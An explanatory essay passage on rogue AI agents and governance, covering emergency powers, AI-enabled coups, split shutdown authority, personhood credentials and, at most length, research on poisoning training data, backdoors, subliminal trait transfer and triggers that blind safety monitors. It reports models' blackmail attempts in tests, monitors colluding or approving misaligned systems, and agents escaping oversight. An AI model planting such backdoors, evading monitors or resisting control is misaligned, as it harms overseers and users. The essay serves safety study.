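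The events of June 2026 partly support each side. The government lifted the export controls after 18 days, so the emergency was not permanent. But by the end, Anthropic had promised more access than before, and other companies had learned what the Commerce Department was willing to do. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because the executive order came first and Anthropic had already been working with the government on testing.

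A rogue AI population would be a harder test of whether governments give up emergency powers, because Higgs's critics mostly rely on crises that ended. Anthropic has advised preparing for replicators that are here to stay. If they are, no victory or treaty would mark when to give the powers back. An expiry date would help only if governments were willing to let the powers lapse. A 1976 US law ends a national emergency after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents kept renewing the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

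### How one captured authority could make a catastrophe worse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains why such powers might be more dangerous with advanced AI. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, who can refuse. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group has fewer people to persuade.

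Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make this easier. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that others trust, and those loyalties might pass to later models if AI helps build its successors. Or a small group could have exclusive access to the most capable AI. Central control adds most to this last danger, because an authority that can switch off any model could leave only its own running.

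Nobody has yet staged a coup in this way, and the argument assumes AI that can replace people in armies and ministries. Davidson and colleagues object to putting everything in the hands of one small group, but they don't oppose all government oversight. They want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, and want several institutions to have access to the best systems.

A misaligned system could also exploit a central authority. An agency that supervised every leading model would probably use AI to read the reports it received, because there would be too many for people to review. A misaligned model in that job could approve other misaligned systems or have their competitors shut down, without taking over anything by force.

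Even an honest authority can weaken defences by mistake. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Those partners lost access on 12 June along with everyone else, and some US organisations waited two weeks to get it back. Rozenshtein warned that controls on foreign staff could also shut out researchers needed to fix the problem. There is no sign that attackers exploited the gap. But if one report of a weakness can lead to an order that cuts off access, an attacker could time a false report to cause such an order when it suits them.

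The earlier takeover example can show how reliable the authority has to be. Suppose central control halves the chance of an attempt, from 5% to 2.5%, so the risk from ordinary attempts falls from 0.3% to 0.15%. But there is also a 0.5% chance that somebody, or some system, captures the authority, and a takeover from there succeeds 80% of the time. The total risk is

0.0015 + 0.005 × 0.80 = 0.0055, or 0.55%.

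That is almost twice the original risk. With these numbers, central control makes people safer only if the chance of capture is below about 0.19%, or 1 in 530. A power only to pause models would be less useful to whoever captured it than a power to direct them, so the 80% success rate would be too high for it.

### Control without concentration

Dividing the authority can make it harder to capture. Suppose a shutdown order needs the approval of two out of three bodies, and each has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control. If these chances are unrelated, the attacker has only about a 0.03% chance of controlling at least two. Similarly, the organisation that manages the internet's central naming system uses the system's master key only when at least three of a group of seven trusted volunteers attend. The benefit mostly disappears if the bodies fail together, as they might if all three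 relied on the same AI model to assess the evidence.

Personhood credentials would do something similar for identity. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues described them in 2024 as a way for people to prove online that they are real without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that an applicant is a person who does not already have a credential, and then approves a secret key that stays on the applicant's phone. The phone can prove to a website that it holds an approved key without showing which one. It also gives the website a pseudonym that stays the same on that site but differs on every other. The site can therefore limit each person to one account, but neither the site nor the issuer can track that person across sites.

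A rogue population would need 10,000 people's credentials to open 10,000 accounts on such a site, and it might buy them. World, a company that Sam Altman co-founded, gives a similar credential to people who let a device scan their eyes, and in 2023 buyers in China reportedly paid people in poorer countries for theirs. At $30 each, 10,000 credentials would cost $300,000. That would deter agents seeking accounts for spam, but perhaps not agents that could use the accounts to steal more than $300,000.

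This privacy also makes problems harder to contain. A site can ban a pseudonym, but it cannot warn other sites about the person behind it. A credential shows only that a person obtained it, so someone can lend theirs to an agent and then lose control of the agent. An agent identity scheme could require that person to be named, but that would remove the anonymity the credential was designed to protect.

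Issuing credentials also gives the issuer power. A government that was the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics, and people without documents might never get one. Having several issuers would reduce that power, but unless they compared records, one person could collect a credential from each and pass the spares to agents.

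## Poisoning experiments and rogue agents as a source of training data

A rogue agent with an account can post on the web, and AI companies train new models on text from the web. Rogue agents' posts could therefore influence future models, even after people have removed the agents.

Agents have already put text where a crawler might find it, such as the messages on the German-language wiki and the hostile article about a software developer. As far as anyone knows, these agents were not trying to influence future models. If a developer trained a model on such text, the pollution would be accidental. Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of material in training data to change how models trained on it behave. Rogue agents could cause either, although nobody has publicly reported one trying to poison a model. The malicious dataset of July 2026 was only a way to break into Hugging Face.

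### From a web page to a model

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. A rogue agent's text reaches pretraining only if a crawler visits the page it is on, the software that extracts plain text from the page keeps it, and the filters don't discard it as junk.

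Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chances for comments on web pages. They took saved pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use, and replaced real comments with their own text. Then they ran these copies through the steps that prepare an open training dataset called Dolma 3. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the inserted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. For a page picked at random, the chance is therefore

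0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

An agent posting for its own purposes would use pages that accept comments, where text has about a 4% chance of reaching the training data. AI companies' private filters may be stricter than the open ones. The chance also depends on the route, since Graf and colleagues found that text in automated advertisements almost never reached the training data.

Material can also enter training data through code and datasets. Developers train on public code, and anyone can upload a dataset that a company might later download for post-training. The most direct route is inside an AI company, where a model can be trained on earlier agents' messages. The model that led the July attack may have learned about message boards this way, and filters for web pages would not have caught those messages.

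### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, published the largest test so far of poisoning in pretraining, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. These documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase, called a trigger. A hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor. Ordinary tests can miss it because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

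The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. The table compares the two assumptions for documents of 1,680 tokens, the average length in the experiment. The last row describes a hypothetical dataset closer in size to those of leading models.

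| Training data | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-parameter model) | About 7,000 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-parameter model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 15 trillion tokens | About 8.9 million | 0.000003% |

If poisoning takes a fixed number of documents, such as 250, rather than a fixed share of the dataset, a larger dataset gives poisoners more places to hide those documents without requiring more of them.

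Zhou and Freeman considered a population of 133,000 copies running on hijacked devices. At 0.39 tokens a second each, the copies would write about 52,000 tokens a second. If crawlers visited every page they wrote on and 4% of the text survived, the population would need about three and a half minutes to get 250 documents' worth of text into the training data, but about 12 weeks to fill 0.1% of the 15 trillion tokens.

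Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining. Producing gibberish is very simple, so their result does not show that 250 documents could teach a model a more complex behaviour, such as concealing another agent's break-in. They also did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text. Anthropic describes the behaviours as low-stakes.

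In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether poisoned pretraining data could plant a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's program. They poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands. In the tests where 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, they compared two kinds of trigger. With a trigger that could occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of prompts. With a rare trigger, the figure was about 10%.

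When Hu and colleagues cut the number of documents to 2,500, still with the rare trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts, even though this was ten times the number of documents that reliably produced gibberish. The result comes from a single training run, but even a 1.4% rate would be serious in an agent with millions of users.

Accidental pollution would rarely create a backdoor, because it would rarely link the same trigger to the same behaviour across many documents, as the poisoned documents in the experiments did. The most likely exception is a population that spreads by copying text files, as the essay on personality self-replicators describes. If the agents left their instructions on public sites, the same phrases could appear hundreds of times alongside the same actions. Developers usually remove exact duplicates, but slightly altered copies might remain. This is speculation,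 because the experiments used deliberately designed documents.

### Whether reading about misaligned AI makes a model misaligned

Text can also influence a model more generally through how it portrays the behavior of AI systems. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed only in their training text about AI. For two of them, about 1% of the training text consisted of added documents about AI systems behaving well or badly in high-stakes situations.

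The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model could make its successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| What the model read | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
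|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about misaligned AI had a small effect, limited to the scenarios they covered, while those about aligned AI had a much larger effect that extended to other scenarios.

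Post-training reduced some of these differences. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the one also trained on documents about aligned AI still did so 9% of the time. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. But the harmful effect could last when models were trained on these documents only late in pretraining.

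In March 2026, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a similar experiment on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. OpenAI researchers trained it on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. The documents still affected its answers to similar multiple-choice questions. But in realistic tests of chat and agents, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI did about as well on average as the one trained on documents about aligned AI, and neither had any safety training.

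The Next Web (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil" for its models' attempts at blackmail in tests. Anthropic knows its own training data, but it offered this explanation after the fact, and the controlled experiments are better evidence. They suggest that negative text does affect small models, but that the effect often disappears with further training.

A rogue population would struggle to write enough text to influence models in this way. The hijacked devices would have to write nonstop for more than two years to fill 1% of a 15-trillion-token dataset, on the same assumptions as before. The population might have more influence through what people wrote about it. A lasting outbreak would produce years of news reports, arguments and fiction about AI agents that escape and deceive people. Removing discussion of AI from the training data cut misaligned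 choices from 45% to 31%, so existing writing about AI may have a larger effect than the documents the researchers added.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too. The effect depended on both models starting from the same pretrained weights.

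*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those numbers by shifting in the same direction, and so picks up the preference. In a different model, that direction has a slightly different effect.

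Sharing a base model makes a large difference to subliminal learning but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small models on number lists and counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's favorite animal more strongly than every comparison model did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical (median) rise in preference in those runs |
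|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also mostly vanished when they changed the model's standing instructions between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) partly disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA, and 3% of the time after training all its weights. But with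 far more lists, training all the weights could also pass on the preference.

Skills can pass between models, as can a taste for animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model got better at counting letters by training on a more skilled copy's answers to unrelated questions. In the most successful version, its accuracy rose from about 27% to 60%. A Nemotron model, which has a different base, gained almost nothing from a similar dataset. *Beyond Owls* also found that backdoors could pass between models.

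Rogue agents would meet the condition most easily if they ran a popular open-weight model. If a population ran on Qwen and a small company trained its own copy of the same Qwen model on the agents' writing, the two would share a base. The company would probably use LoRA to save money. A new model that OpenAI or Anthropic pretrained from scratch would have a different base, so number lists from a Qwen agent should have little effect on it. But a company may build several versions of a model on one base, and the condition would hold if it trained the next version on records of its own agents without noticing that they had misbehaved.

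Ordinary text can carry a preference further than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it answered everyday questions. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target. The preference still passed from Google's Gemma 3 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found faint traces of the preference in the text, which may explain how it crossed between model families.

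The share of poisoned data mattered here, unlike in the 250-document experiment. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000 (both 40%). A general preference therefore seems easier to dilute than a backdoor, which makes accidental pollution less worrying for large models trained mostly on human text.

### Model collapse

People used to worry more that training on AI text would by itself ruin later models. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation of models trains mainly on the previous generation's output, quality and variety decline until the output is useless. They called this model collapse.

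Later work found that model collapse happens mostly when synthetic text replaces human text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), errors levelled off when researchers kept the original data and added each generation's output to it. In a simplified calculation, equal errors accumulate without limit if each generation trains only on the newest text. If earlier text is kept, so that generation n's text is 1/n of the total, it adds 1/n² as much error as the first generation's, and the total error, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, never exceeds 1.65 times the first generation's.

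*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues that mixing in synthetic data can still harm models unless its share shrinks towards zero. But rogue agents would add text to the web without deleting what people had written, so collapse is one of the less likely ways for them to damage future models.

### How well the defences work

Filtering can take little computing power. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that searches documents for suspicious words and sends the ones it flags to a small AI classifier. The whole process used about 0.83% as much computing as training the model. The filter targeted information related to biological weapons, which has a recognisable vocabulary, but text by rogue agents may not have one. Word lists also remove a lot of harmless text, and the one Tice and colleagues used to find discussion of AI flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

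A filter also has to be extremely good if 250 documents are enough to poison a model. If agents placed 25,000 poisoned documents in a dataset, a filter that caught 99% of them would still leave 250.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that work on the data, and none reliably stopped their attack. These included telling an AI filter exactly how the attack worked and having another model paraphrase every answer. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) instead has an AI read a dataset and predict whether a model trained on it will misbehave. Removing the examples it flagged usually improved models' answers to multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open conversation was unclear.

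Records of origin would let a developer leave out text it could not trace to a trusted source. Hu et al. and Draganov et al. both recommend this, but they did not measure how well it works. Rogue agents that pose as people would get around weak record requirements, and strict requirements would exclude much of what people write anonymously. Old archives are more reliable, because a page that Common Crawl saved in 2020 can't contain the work of agents from 2026, but they contain nothing about later events.

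Later training removes some kinds of influence much better than others. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over its rival in pretraining data. After instruction training, about 40% of the effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million. Hu and colleagues found the opposite pattern with their backdoor, which was strongest in the largest model and survived post-training almost intact. A likely reason is that ordinary post-training has many opportunities to correct a general preference but hardly ever includes the backdoor's trigger.

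A small amount of later training can also undo much of a model's earlier training. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about a set of rules for sending out trading ships. When the rules conflicted with profit, the model followed them 90% of the time, but this fell to 13% after the researchers changed 164 of the 8,192 examples in its final training to favour profit. Developers could correct pollution with a small amount of final training, but a small polluted dataset at that stage could also undo their work. Both versions of the model described and endorsed the rules equally well, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

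Safety training can also hide a problem from the usual tests. Models trained on insecure code, which rogue agents would probably write a lot of, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test, but it still gave many on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the coding data.

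### Models that oversee other models

If a rogue population lasted, some of its writing would almost certainly end up in training data. This would be unlikely to noticeably change a leading model unless someone intended it to, because text included by accident would be too varied to create a backdoor and too small a share of the data to create a general preference. A small company that trained an open-weight model on text from agents running that same model would be at greater risk.

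Deliberate poisoning is more plausible, and models that monitor other AI systems would be attractive targets. Gibberish is harmless in a chatbot, but a monitor that wrote it whenever a log contained the trigger could not report the log's contents. Operators could guard against this by treating any unreadable report as an alarm. A monitor that described an attack as routine would be much harder to catch, but none of these experiments has shown that a few hundred documents could produce one.

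General text about monitors that fail seems less dangerous. One of the documents in OpenAI's experiment was about an AI monitor that chose to stay silent about a flaw in another AI's code. After reasoning training, the model trained on such documents did about as well on average as a model that wasn't in the agent tests, which included one on collusion.

Pollution would be most harmful if it made several monitors fail together. In the earlier invented takeover example, an attempt escapes detection 20% of the time and the overall risk is 0.3%. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the attempt includes a trigger that blinds every monitor. It then escapes detection

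0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%

of the time, and the risk rises to 0.42%. Using monitors from different companies would help less than it seems to if the companies had all trained them on the same polluted pages. Common Crawl supplies about 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in two other well-known open datasets, according to Graf and colleagues. Its archives would also keep the agents' text after a clean-up, so developers would have to go on filtering it out of new models for years.
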